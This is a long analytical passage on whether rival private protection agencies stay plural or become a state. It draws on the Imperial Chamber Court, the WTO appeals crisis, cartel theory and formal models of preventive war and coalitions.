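A larger network can threaten to expel an agency that disobeys the court. If Able has one dispute a year with each of four agencies like Baker, it gets 12 a year under the court. If all four stop arbitrating with Able and fight it, Able gets 10. But if only Baker fights and the other three back down, Able gets 14.5, which is more than it gets by obeying. At least three of the four have to fight to leave Able worse off, and each of them would do better in its own dispute by backing down.

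Cowen and Sutter suggest that a network could hold its members to the boycott by expelling any member that made a separate deal with an outsider, no longer hiring arbitrators who served outsiders, and helping any member whose firm stand led to violence. They point to the medieval merchant guilds, which boycotted cities whose rulers had seized merchants' goods. As trade with a city fell, each merchant who still came became more valuable to its ruler, who could then credibly promise not to rob him. A few defectors could therefore defeat a boycott, which held only because the guild threatened to expel them. Expulsion thus requires a clear membership, a way of detecting breaches and benefits that members would hate to lose, and the network could also use this power against honest newcomers.

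Under collective enforcement, other agencies send forces to help Baker. This may push Able's payoff from fighting below 2, in which case Able will obey even if it never expects to deal with Baker again. Able can be the strongest member and still have to obey, unless it can beat the combined forces likely to oppose it, either alone or with allies.

### The Imperial Chamber Court

The Holy Roman Empire tried both expulsion and collective enforcement. It consisted of hundreds of principalities, cities and lordships in and around present-day Germany, under an elected emperor. Its nobles had long had a right to pursue their claims by feud, and the historian Peter Wilson counted 278 noble feuds in the region of Franconia alone between 1440 and 1570, according to the podcast History of the Germans' *A Diet of Worms (1495 Edition)* (2026).

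On 7 August 1495, at an assembly in Worms, King Maximilian I banned feuds permanently. According to Baumbach's *Ewiger Landfrieden 1495*, rulers had announced similar but temporary restrictions several times since 1467. The same assembly founded the Imperial Chamber Court, which was to be independent of the emperor. Ranieri's *Reichskammergericht (Imperial Chamber Court)* (2012) describes the court mainly as compensation for the nobles' loss of the right to feud. Able and Baker make the same exchange when they give up fighting and accept a judge.

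The text of the ban, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Imperial Reform (1495)*, shows how the princes meant to enforce it. Anyone who broke the peace fell under the imperial ban, a form of outlawry. Others could then seize him and his property without legal liability, and any agreement to help him became void. People nearby had to join the pursuit when called. If the offender had a fortress or powerful protectors, the court's chief judge could bring the matter to the annual assembly, whose members had to send help "without delay". If the next assembly was too far off, the judge could call an emergency meeting.

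These arrangements took effect slowly. According to German History in Documents and Images, the court and the regional groups of territories created in 1512 took a generation or more to become secure. The Deutschlandmuseum, a history museum in Berlin, says that the ban on feuds took decades to enforce. Wilson's count extends 75 years past the ban. The court stopped work several times in its early years and had no lasting seat until it settled in Speyer in 1527.

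Enforcement could succeed when a strong prince had his own reasons to carry it out. In 1563 the Franconian knight Wilhelm von Grumbach seized the city of Würzburg, and the emperor put him under the ban. A Saxon duke sheltered him, hoping to recover his family's lost rank of elector. Elector Augustus of Saxony, who now held that rank, besieged them both in Gotha and had Grumbach executed in 1567. The emperor, not the court, had issued this ban, but the court's judgments depended on the same kind of help.

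The strongest members were much harder to control. From the middle of the sixteenth century, emperors granted privileges that limited the court's power to hear appeals, though Ranieri notes that people could still complain to it when a local court refused or delayed justice. Collective enforcement had been enough against a knight and a minor duke, but it failed against Prussia. In 1757 the imperial assembly raised an army against Prussia, whose king, Frederick II, had invaded Saxony. Prussia defeated that army and its French allies at Rossbach in November.

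Even so, the court lasted until the Empire dissolved in 1806. It heard suits by subjects against their own rulers, and it resumed work in Wetzlar after fleeing a French army at the end of the seventeenth century. Its method of appointing judges probably helped it last. From 1507 the Empire's princes and other members had the right and duty to propose judges, and later the sitting judges chose among the candidates, so one hostile prince could not leave the court without judges. The Empire is an imperfect test of whether a court's judgments can be enforced without a superior power, because the emperor had his own lands, soldiers and rival supreme court. But he could not impose the court's judgments on the larger princes without other princes' help.

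### How the WTO lost its court of appeal

No single power rules the members of the World Trade Organization. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a temporary panel hears the case, and until 2019 the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members. If the loser did not comply, the winner could obtain permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Other members do not join in, and they have no procedure for expelling a country that ignores a ruling. The penalty therefore depends on how much trade with the winner matters to the loser.

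Large members could tolerate that penalty even when the system worked. The United States lost a copyright case to the European Union in 2000 (DS160) and a steel case to Japan in 2001 (DS184). In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative reported that the administration was still conferring with Congress about how to resolve them.

The WTO's Appellate Body needed three members to hear a case, and each appointment needed the consent of every WTO member. The United States blocked appointments as terms expired, until fewer than three members remained. According to *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the WTO has not guaranteed a binding settlement with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019. A losing government can escape a ruling by appealing "into the void", because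 nobody hears the appeal and the winner cannot retaliate until it is over.

Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, counted how often governments blocked World Trade Organization panel rulings by appealing to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear cases. Panels issued 25 reports from 2020 to 2022, and in 22 of those disputes the parties were free to make such an appeal. One of them did in 18 cases, and in 17 of these it was the country accused of breaking the rules. The United States filed eight of the appeals and India three, but Morocco, Indonesia and other smaller economies also filed some. New complaints fell from an average of 24 a year to about seven, and Pahis thinks the risk of winning a ruling that the loser could block was almost certainly one reason.

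The American case against the Appellate Body deserves some weight. The United States holds that the judges created obligations to which it had never agreed, and that limits on their power protect American sovereignty. Appeals had also become slow. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, found that the last 20 took 360 days on average, four times the 90-day limit. A government may reasonably stop obeying a court that departs from the agreed rules. Yet the United States has also taken advantage of the lack of a working court, which it caused, and it could free itself from the court just by withholding its consent to new judges, without leaving the WTO or openly defying a judgment.

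### A court without its strongest member

In April 2020, 19 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) to replace the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals. They promised not to block rulings in disputes with one another by appealing to the defunct body, and to send appeals to three arbitrators drawn from a pool of ten. The arbitrators' award is final, and the usual WTO rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it.

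Governments make this promise before they know which side of a future dispute they will be on. In the confrontation game, a court is worth 3 on average to an agency that does not yet know the verdict, but only 2 to one that has just lost. Pahis likewise argues that WTO members find it harder to agree on arbitration once a dispute has taken shape. The promise also binds members only toward one another. The EU, China and Pakistan all belonged to the arrangement, yet each appealed a ruling into the void when its opponent did not belong. They seem to follow the court more because their partners do than out of respect for courts in general.

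The table shows four disputes. The interim arrangement covered DS591 and DS611 but not the two cases against the United States.

| Case | Complaint | Ruling | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS591 | EU against Colombia, over duties on frozen fries | Arbitrators upheld most of the findings against Colombia in December 2022 | Colombia revoked the duties in March 2026 |
| DS611 | EU against China, over court orders in patent disputes | Arbitrators issued an award in July 2025 | China announced that it had withdrawn the policy |
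| DS623 | China against the United States, over clean-energy tax credits | A panel ruled for China in January 2026 | The United States appealed into the void |
| DS646 | Brazil against the United States, over additional duties | None yet | The United States opposed a panel in November 2026 |

In the Colombian case, the arbitrators took 74 days to issue their award. Pauwelyn, who was one of them, concluded that the arrangement worked. Colombia took more than three years after the award to remove the duties, and a panel found in October 2025 that its first attempt to comply still broke the rules. The European Commission (2026) puts the affected exports at about €19.3 million a year, so Colombia gave up little by obeying a much larger trading partner.

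The Chinese case is a harder test, because China is a great power and the EU cannot easily coerce it. Chinese courts had been issuing orders that stopped companies from suing over patents in other countries. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, a panel found that this amounted to a policy but rejected most of the EU's claims. The case then went to the arbitrators. The European Commission reports that China announced the policy's withdrawal after a ruling in the EU's favour. China IPR (2026), a blog on Chinese patent law, questions how much has changed, because China's highest court has not publicly repudiated the doctrine and recent Chinese materials still present such orders as legitimate. China has at least accepted the ruling in public, as a country would if it valued its future dealings with the EU and the other members.

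The United States behaved differently in the case it lost to China. The panel ruled on 30 January 2026 that tax credits rewarding the use of American-made content broke several WTO agreements (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). At a meeting on 24 February, the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to fill the Appellate Body. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States also chose to appeal the ruling to that body.

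The arrangement has grown without the United States. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, it covered 62 WTO members, counting the EU's 27 countries separately, and 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The participants named in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) include China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom, but not India. One strong member's exit left the others able to keep a court among themselves, but without a binding one for disputes with that member.

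On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked for the 102nd time a proposal to fill the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body, though 132 members supported it. At the same meeting, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, and the United States objected. A country can block such a request only once, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again. If Brazil wins, the United States can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

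## Does a federation of agencies stay plural or become a single power?

Rival agencies that all obey a shared court may still be separate powers, or the court may have turned them into one. Nozick called federated agencies "one unified federal judicial system" and treated them as a single agency from then on. His conclusion that anarchy must end in a state depends on this step, because if the agencies remain separate, people in the same area can still choose between several protectors.

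### Competitors with a common court

Davidson compared federated agencies to telephone companies serving the same area. The companies can connect their equipment so that their customers can call each other, yet still compete on price, service and technology. None of them can charge a monopoly price while its customers are free to switch. Davidson also expected the agencies' service areas to overlap, partly because an agency with scattered clients loses less if an outlaw agency appears in one place. Each agency would then serve only a minority of the people in any area, so none would have a commercial reason to protect everyone there for free, as Nozick's minimal state does.

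Rothbard, in the chapter that Mises Daily republished, accepted that agencies might well agree to take their disputes to third parties, but he rejected Nozick's inference that they would then form one system. Two agencies in a dispute need only one arbitrator, and other pairs can choose different ones, so there could be thousands of arbitrators and no supreme court. Rothbard borrowed a comparison from another libertarian, Roy Childs, who thought one might as well say that all the food growers in a market have a monopoly of food. Rothbard also pointed out that Nozick had settled the question by definition, because if two agencies become one as soon as they agree on how to settle their disputes, separate agencies can never be at peace.

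Rothbard is right about the definition, since two countries that sign an extradition treaty are still two countries. But his alternative requires many agreements. Twenty agencies would need 190, one for each pair, whereas each agency would have to join a common court only once. Separate agreements also give weak protection against a strong agency, because a single weaker rival usually can't deter it. If several rivals act together, they need rules about when to join in and what to do with members who don't, so they need a common organisation. Rothbard's many unconnected arbitrators are therefore most plausible where the agencies are similar in strength.

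### How a network could become a cartel

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that a common organisation of this kind could turn into a government. David Friedman, who defends private law enforcement, disagreed, and Cowen restated his case in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994).

Cowen called protection a network industry because each agency needs its competitors' cooperation to have anything to sell. A shopper does not mind if a supermarket is in a price war with its rivals, but a client does mind if other agencies ignore his own agency's decisions, because his agency then can't settle his quarrels with their clients peacefully. Clients will therefore prefer agencies that are on good terms with the others. Agencies with different legal codes also have to agree on how to reach a final decision when their clients' interests clash.

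The network must then deal with agencies that reject its decisions. Friedman thought such outlaws would lose customers. Cowen replied that an outlaw might attract customers by promising never to hand over guilty customers. To stop an outlaw, the network would have to attack it or have every member cut off relations with it. But the network could use the same measures against an honest newcomer, or against a member that charged less than an agreed price. Cowen wrote in 1992 that if punishing potential competitors is too costly, so is punishing outlaws.

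In most industries, newcomers and price-cutters eventually break up a cartel. Suppose that ten agencies have 1,000 clients each, that protection costs 80 per client to provide, and that the agencies agree to charge 120. Each makes a profit of 40,000. An agency that cuts its price to 110 and doubles its number of clients makes 60,000, so the agreement is unlikely to last. In Cowen's network, however, the other nine agencies would stop honouring the price-cutter's verdicts. If disputes arise at random across the population, nine tenths of its original clients' disputes would be with clients of those agencies, so few people would switch to it to save 10.

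Cowen added that the network could divide the market into exclusive territories and start to collect taxes. Nozick's second and third outcomes would then merge, with a shared court maintaining the borders between local monopolies. This division would not depend on force weakening with distance. It would also answer Davidson's question about what would stop clients near a border from switching, because the agency on the other side would have agreed to turn them away. An agreement on territories is also easier to enforce than one on prices, because an agency can hide a discount much more easily than it can hide defending clients in another agency's district.

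Friedman expected there to be too many agencies to collude easily. Cowen answered that police forces and local governments are also numerous, yet they collude. He argued that the important number is how many bodies can give a final decision. If there were too many agencies to collude, there would also be too many to punish renegades. And if they could cooperate only locally, the result would be a number of small governments: "Rather than a united Europe, we will have the Swiss confederacy." Cowen expected these to merge to some extent, as small governments have throughout history.

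### Who would enforce the cartel

The economist Bryan Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, replied that shunning an outlaw and shunning a price-cutter are different kinds of boycott. An agency avoids a violent or dishonest firm to protect itself, since dealing with such a firm could get the agency's employees or clients killed. A price-cutter, however, is still a good partner for arbitration. An agency that refuses to deal with it gives up a peaceful settlement for the benefit of the whole industry, and would prefer that another agency do so instead. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, developed this into a distinction between self-enforcing cooperation, which includes arbitration, and non-self-enforcing cooperation, which includes collusion.

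Suppose one of the ten agencies cuts its prices. Forcing it back into line would cost one loyal agency 10,000 in fights and make each of the nine loyal agencies, including the one that fights, 2,000 better off. The nine would gain 18,000 in total before the cost of fighting, but the agency that fought would lose 8,000 overall, so it will make peace with the price-cutter unless somebody pays or threatens it.

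This is a good reply to the claim that any network able to restrain outlaws can also fix prices, but it explains the treatment of outlaws less well. An agency that protects its guilty clients but otherwise keeps its word may be a tolerable partner for everyone except its clients' victims. If so, punishing it would also be a sacrifice for the common good. The stronger such an agency is, the less the others can rely on self-interest alone to restrain it.

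Caplan also argued that a network has most power over its members when they all deal with one another constantly, when it owns something they could not afford separately, such as a card company's central computer, and when they have no other business to fall back on. He thought each condition would hold only weakly for protection agencies. Most crime is local, so Los Angeles might have 20 agencies that often dealt with one another but rarely with an agency in Boston. Each case differs from the next, so a central court would save little on costs. An expelled agency could also continue to guard buildings and patrol streets. Caplan pictured perhaps ten, 20 or 30 weak networks, linked by contracts between pairs, and admitted that this was as speculative as Cowen's picture.

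Cowen and Caplan disagree less about geography than they seem to. If most disputes are local, agencies have little reason to maintain a national cartel, but they may have plenty of reason to maintain a local one. Caplan's argument is more convincing against Cowen's united Europe than against his Swiss confederacy. A client in Los Angeles would face a monopoly if all 20 local agencies formed a cartel, however many networks existed elsewhere.

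### Refusing to arbitrate with a newcomer

Cowen and Sutter conceded in 2005 that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration. But they argued that a network can become dangerous just by keeping newcomers out, which is much easier than fixing prices.

In their example, an agency called Young Guns tries to enter the market. The existing agencies vote to keep it out of their network and forbid members to arbitrate with outsiders. In any dispute with Young Guns, a member is supposed to stand firm and demand that it back down. Young Guns must then either fight constantly, which is expensive, or give way and fail its clients.

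The boycott could ruin Young Guns while doing almost no harm to each member of the network. If disputes arise at random and Young Guns has 1 per cent of the population as clients, 99 per cent of their disputes are with clients of the network's members, but only 1 per cent of the disputes involving a member's clients are with clients of Young Guns.

A member might still prefer a quiet settlement to a fight, so the network would again rely on the threat of expulsion. In the example of the ten agencies, an agency that would lose 8,000 by fighting will still fight if it believes the threat and would lose more by being expelled. The network could also detect cheats by watching which arbitrators took cases from outsiders. Even without a threat, a member may benefit from standing firm, because backing down to a newcomer could lose it clients to tougher members. In an ordinary cartel, by contrast,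 a member that breaks a price agreement gains clients.

The network could also offer Young Guns arbitration by a biased judge, who would rule in its favor just often enough to prevent violence. In the confrontation game, Young Guns would do better under any court that let it win now and then than by always backing down. It might therefore sign the agreement, and the network would look open to newcomers to an outsider.

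Agencies could also use the threat of expulsion to change a member's law. Suppose a two-thirds vote can expel a member, and one agency lets its clients grow and sell drugs while all the others enforce a ban. The others can tell it to adopt the ban or leave, and if it leaves it will be in the same position as Young Guns. The agencies would remain separately owned firms, but clients could no longer choose between different laws, which was one of the main attractions of having several agencies.

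Cowen and Sutter called the final step, from such a network to a government, more speculative. If a core group of agencies managed to impose taxes, clients would have to pay whether they liked the service or not, and price competition would end.

The argument is weakest where the newcomer starts with a whole community. If Young Guns signed up an entire valley in which four fifths of disputes were between neighbours, a boycott by agencies that refused to arbitrate with it would affect only the remaining fifth. Young Guns could survive that and would then have a territory of its own. A boycott is much more effective against an agency whose clients are scattered among those of its rivals, which is the kind of competition Davidson and Rothbard hoped for.

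### Guilds, clearing houses and college football

Both sides cite the medieval merchant guilds. Caplan and Stringham used them as an example of self-enforcing cooperation, although the guilds' boycotts depended on the threat of expulsion. Cowen and Sutter added that guilds, once organised, often restricted entry to benefit their existing members. Cowen and Sutter's reading of this case is more convincing, because the organisation that restrained rulers also kept out competition.

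American banks are better evidence for Caplan and Stringham. In the nineteenth century, they formed clearing houses to settle payments with one another. *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, as excerpted in *In Pre-Antitrust U.S. Banking, Networks (Clearinghouses) Arose* (2020), describes how the clearing houses checked that applicants had enough capital, inspected members' books, fined members that broke the rules and expelled the worst offenders. They had many of the same tools as Cowen's network, but they failed to fix interest rates.

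Members could also leave. The Suffolk Bank of Boston ran a club of banks called the Suffolk system. Some members found the rules too strict and complained that the bank was high-handed. Discontented bankers founded a rival, the Bank of Mutual Redemption, and many of the Suffolk's clients moved to it when it opened in 1858. The economist Kevin Dowd, whose account Caplan and Stringham quote, thought the market could support only one clearing house. If so, the members could protect themselves without two lasting networks, as long as they could replace the one they had.

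The Suffolk Bank, however, could not send armed men after the banks that left, which operated under the protection of state courts and police. Those banks could also take deposits and make loans whatever the clearing house did, as Caplan observed of banks in general. An agency that left a protection network would not fully have either advantage, because its former partners would be armed and its clients would still have disputes with those partners' clients. The clearing houses show that a network can punish misconduct without fixing prices, but they are a poor guide to what happens when the network itself controls the use of force.

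Caplan and Stringham's modern example is the credit card. Thousands of banks belong to the Visa and Mastercard networks but still compete with one another for cardholders, while the networks compete with each other. Caplan had acknowledged in 1993 that the competition within each network might be due to antitrust laws, under which Visa could have been taken to court for setting common interest rates for its members.

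Cowen and Sutter consider the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) the clearest case of a network turning into a cartel. Colleges formed it in the early twentieth century to make American football less violent. Somebody had to write rules, schedule games and identify violators. In 1952 the members approved penalties for colleges that paid their players. The association later limited athletes' compensation to tuition, room and board, although the major teams earned millions of dollars. A rival association existed, but the limit remained. A college could hardly leave on its own because its team needed opponents.

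The NCAA is a closer match for a protection network than the banks are, because its members had little use for their teams outside it. But antitrust litigation finally weakened its limit on athletes' pay, and a settlement allowed colleges to begin paying them directly in 2025. Like the card companies, the NCAA operated under a government that could intervene, so neither example shows how a network would develop with no authority above it.

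Cowen and Sutter also take the existence of governments everywhere as a sign that people find it easy to cooperate in order to coerce. This is strong evidence that stateless orders seldom last, but weak evidence about federations, because many governments began with conquest. In an earlier article, *The Costs of Cooperation* (1999), they argue that the conditions that help people provide public goods also support business cartels and racial discrimination. Firms that refuse good customers or workers lose money, yet such boycotts have lasted. Caplan assumed that collusion would rarely have an ideology behind it. But if a network presented newcomers as dangerous or disloyal, its members might be willing to lose money to exclude them.

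### Antitrust rules for private courts

In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) proposed a compromise in which private firms make, judge and enforce the law, while a central government prevents them from colluding and defends the country against invasion. He agreed with Friedman that outlaws would probably lose customers, and with Caplan that network effects might be weak. But he argued that successful collusion could do so much harm that even a small chance of it would deter most people from choosing a fully private system.

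Hanson thought a government limited to defence and antitrust might stay within those limits if the public regarded these as its only legitimate tasks. If public opinion always came to favour more government than that, he argued, private agencies would also end up acting like governments, because their customers would want them to.

The proposal is reasonable as policy, but accepting it means abandoning the claim that a federation can stay plural by itself. A government strong enough to break up a cartel of armed agencies is a dominant protective agency in Nozick's sense. People could choose between courts, but a single power would guarantee that choice.

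The history of the telephone, Davidson's example, illustrates both the need for such a guarantee and its limits. Independent companies entered the American market in 1893, when the Bell System's patents expired. Until about 1913 they had few connections with Bell's exchanges, and companies refused to connect as a way to fight rivals. The independents survived those 20 years, some of them in places that Bell had not bothered to serve, much as Young Guns might survive in its valley. But customer demand did not reliably lead competing companies to connect their customers.

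In 1913 the US government sued Bell's parent company, AT&T, for monopoly. *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment* recounts that AT&T settled by agreeing to let independent local companies connect to its long-distance network. According to a text published by the FCC, the US communications regulator, these terms created a new barrier. Independents that connected had to use only AT&T's long-distance lines wherever they could. This gave them less reason to build their own network, and a competitor would have had to copy AT&T's entire system. Customers could still find several local companies, but calls between cities went through AT&T, so by Cowen's way of counting the system was a single power with many branches.

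### Three tests of plurality

The number of final arbiters, meaning bodies whose decisions nobody can appeal, is therefore a better measure of how plural a federation is than the number of agencies. To count them, one can follow disputes between different pairs of agencies up to the last appeal and see which bodies decide them. Twenty agencies under one supreme court have one final arbiter. Rothbard's agencies might have hundreds, and the Holy Roman Empire had two supreme courts. One should also check whether the arbiters are independent, because a hundred arbitrators who would all lose their work if they displeased the same committee are closer to one arbiter than to a hundred.

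Whether a federation stays plural also depends partly on whether newcomers can enter. A network can admit a newcomer and then give it biased judges, so a newcomer that follows the common procedures should get arbitration on the same terms as an old member. Entry requirements can be legitimate, as the clearing houses' capital tests probably were, but they are more suspicious if existing members are exempt or if the newcomer's competitors decide whether it has passed.

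Finally, members must be able to leave and still protect their clients, which depends on how many leave together. If disputes arise at random among the clients of ten equal agencies and one agency leaves alone, 90 per cent of its clients' disputes are with clients of the other nine, but only 10 per cent of the disputes those clients have are with clients of the agency that left. If four leave together, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent, and the remaining six have a strong reason to negotiate. The right to leave would lose much of its value if the network could punish members for planning to leave together.

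A federation can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it has a single final court but members can realistically leave, they can abandon a court that abuses its position, as clients abandoned the Suffolk Bank. If it has many final arbiters, but each is supreme in an exclusive territory and all agree to keep newcomers out, clients have no more choice than they would under a single agency, unless they move.

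## When does a balance between agencies break down?

Agencies can coexist by holding separate territories or by obeying a shared court, but both arrangements depend on the agencies' relative strength. If one agency is growing, the others can foresee that the arrangement will fail and may attack while the balance still holds.

### A promise the rising agency cannot keep

War is wasteful, so two sides that agree on who would probably win should both gain by dividing the prize accordingly without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to do so. A side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself not to use its strength, so its rival has little reason to accept a deal that relies on its restraint. The rival may prefer to attack preventively, because the other side is growing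 stronger rather than because it is about to strike.

Suppose agencies A and B divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war this year settles who gets both prizes and reduces each side's total by 0.1. A makes the offers, and B either accepts or fights. A's probability of winning a war is 0.3 this year and 0.7 next year.

If B fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.1, or 1.3. If it waits, A can give it at most this year's whole prize, worth 1. Next year a war would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 to B, so A would not have to offer more than 0.2. B therefore gets at most 1.2 by waiting, so it fights now. The table shows how the decision changes with the size of A's rise.

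| A's chance of winning next year | B's gain from fighting now | The most B can get by waiting | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Indifferent |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Fight |

If A's chance of winning is p this year and q next year, and war costs c, B fights when 2(1 − p) − c is greater than 1 + (1 − q) − c. This simplifies to q > 2p, so B attacks if A's chance of winning more than doubles. The cost cancels because it also lowers the offer that B would accept next year. If A already has a one-half chance of winning, that chance can't more than double, so in this example B attacks only when A is still weak but growing fast.

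A also loses by the war, from which it would get only 2 × 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.5. If A gave B all of this year's prize and 0.35 of next year's, B would get 1.35 and A 0.65, and both would be better off than if they fought. A would gladly promise this today, but next year it could offer 0.2 instead, and B would take it. Fearon points out that B cannot commit itself either. If B could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would not need to attack now.

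Both sides here have judged each other's strength and intentions correctly. As Fearon puts it, the declining side, here B, fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a later attack by A. In his example, the war over Kuwait, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of more of the Gulf's oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

The rising side can sometimes prevent war by limiting its own growth. If A limits its chance of winning to 0.6, B no longer gains by attacking, and A ends up with 0.7 instead of 0.5. Under an old custom of European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this custom as a way of limiting growth to avoid war.

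### How much growth is too much

With only two prizes, A can hand over half of everything at stake before it becomes strong. If ten prizes remain and A's chance of winning rises after the first, A can hand over at most that first prize, a tenth of the total. B then fights if A's chance grows by more than a ninth, for example from 0.3 to 0.34.

But a cost of 0.1 is tiny compared with ten prizes, and real wars do lasting damage. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumed instead that war destroys a fraction d of all future benefits. If the future matters almost as much as the present, the declining side fights when its rival's chance of winning will rise by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is about 0.11 if war destroys a tenth of the benefits and 0.5 if it destroys a third. If war destroys half, no rise is large enough to cause one. A balance between powers that could ruin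 each other may therefore survive shifts that would cause a war between less destructive rivals.

Powell also gave a more general condition. War is unavoidable if the value of fighting to the rising side increases from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by keeping the peace. In the two-year example, that value rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, while peace saves 0.2, so the condition isn't met. B attacks only because A makes the offers and can give B the least it would accept. If B made next year's offer, it could keep 0.4 and leave A with 0.6, which is all A would get from a war. Waiting would then be worth up to 1.4 to B, and A's chance of winning would have to rise above 0.8 before B attacked. Rules that protect the weaker side's share can thus avert some preventive wars, as long as the stronger side still obeys them.

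Powell's condition concerns the shift in each period, so the speed of a shift matters as well as its size. A rise from 0.3 to 0.7 may pass peacefully in ten small steps even if it would not in a single jump, because the rising side can make concessions along the way.

### First strikes, mountain passes and the cost of standing guard

Powell found the same mechanism behind two other kinds of war. One is preemptive war, in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Suppose two equal agencies are dividing a prize of 1, each loses 0.1 by fighting, and whichever strikes first wins with a probability of 0.65. Each can expect 0.55 from striking first, and no division can give both that much. An agency that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

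Fearon doubted that the advantage of attacking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about this advantage, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought the advantage mostly makes other causes of war worse by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

The other kind of war arises when the thing in dispute is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, and the refusal led to the Winter War. According to Fearon, the Finns were reluctant largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press them for more. Fearon later showed that a series of small concessions need not end in war if each shifts the balance only slightly. Conceding a mountain pass is more dangerous because it can shift the balance a great deal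 at once. When Powell reworked Fearon's model so that war did lasting damage, he found that the shift had to be fairly large to cause war. Still, if mountains hold a border in place, neither agency can safely give them up in a bargain.

A balance can also fail when no agency's strength changes. Powell noted that a government may prefer to fight if a war would cost less than deterring its rival indefinitely. Suppose two equal agencies each take half of a yearly prize of 1 and spend 0.1 a year on guarding it, which leaves each with 0.4. A war would cost each side 1 and give each an even chance of holding the whole prize with no rival to guard against. That chance is worth 0.5 a year on average, 0.1 more than under the balance. If they expect the rivalry to last more than ten years, each does better by fighting, unless they can agree to disarm and trust each other to do it.

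### Preventive wars in practice

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon was more cautious about the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. But the Germans also seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Their fear made them more willing to risk a war, but was not enough to cause one. Levy reports in *Preventive War* that historians have found "better now than later" reasoning in many decisions to go to war.

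Statistical tests are difficult because they have to measure what leaders expected. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) built a model of future power to do this. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, another state became more likely to start a war against it, as Fearon's argument predicts. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) adds the theoretical result that unlikely but extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous.

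However, agencies and governments can often choose whether to grow. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* argues that if rivals can fully observe an investment in military power, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. In this account, war requires uncertainty, as when a government hopes to build a new weapon in secret and its rivals may attack on suspicion. The more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a country that was not building a weapon. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state that is about to develop superintelligent AI, where the size of the shift in power and the difficulty of observing it would matter.

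### Coalitions among three powers

A third agency can help preserve a balance by joining the weaker side. Suppose agencies A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the total strength, and the stronger side always wins. No agency can defeat the other two, since even A has only 40 against their 60. Any two can defeat the third, but the weaker partner in each alliance has a reason to refuse. If B and C destroy A, C is left alone with a stronger neighbour. The same fear keeps B from joining A against C. Three powers that distrust one another can therefore be at peace because each needs the others as protection. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) traces this argument to the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin. Similarly, peace can hold among three agencies when each would beat one of the others and lose to the third.

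If the strengths change to 55, 25 and 20, the two weaker agencies together have only 45, so the strongest can defeat both at once. The balance ends when one agency has more than half of the total strength, however willing the others are to cooperate.

Polborn and Polborn show that peace is much more fragile if the stronger side sometimes loses. In their model, the probability that attackers with combined strength a defeat defenders with strength d is a^α/(a^α + d^α), so a higher α makes strength more decisive. In peacetime each party receives a share of the benefits equal to its share of strength, and the last survivor receives everything. The table shows the possible alliances among parties with strengths 40, 35 and 25 when α is 2, assuming the partners fight each other after a victory.

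| Alliance | Target | Chance that the attack succeeds | Stronger partner's chance of taking everything | Weaker partner's chance of taking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 35 | 25 | 90% | 51% | 39% |
| 40 and 25 | 35 | 78% | 56% | 22% |
| 35 and 25 | 40 | 69% | 46% | 23% |

The two strongest agencies would both gain by attacking the weakest. The middle one can expect 39 per cent instead of its peacetime 35, even though it knows it will have to fight its stronger partner afterwards. The weakest would do slightly better at peace than in either alliance open to it.

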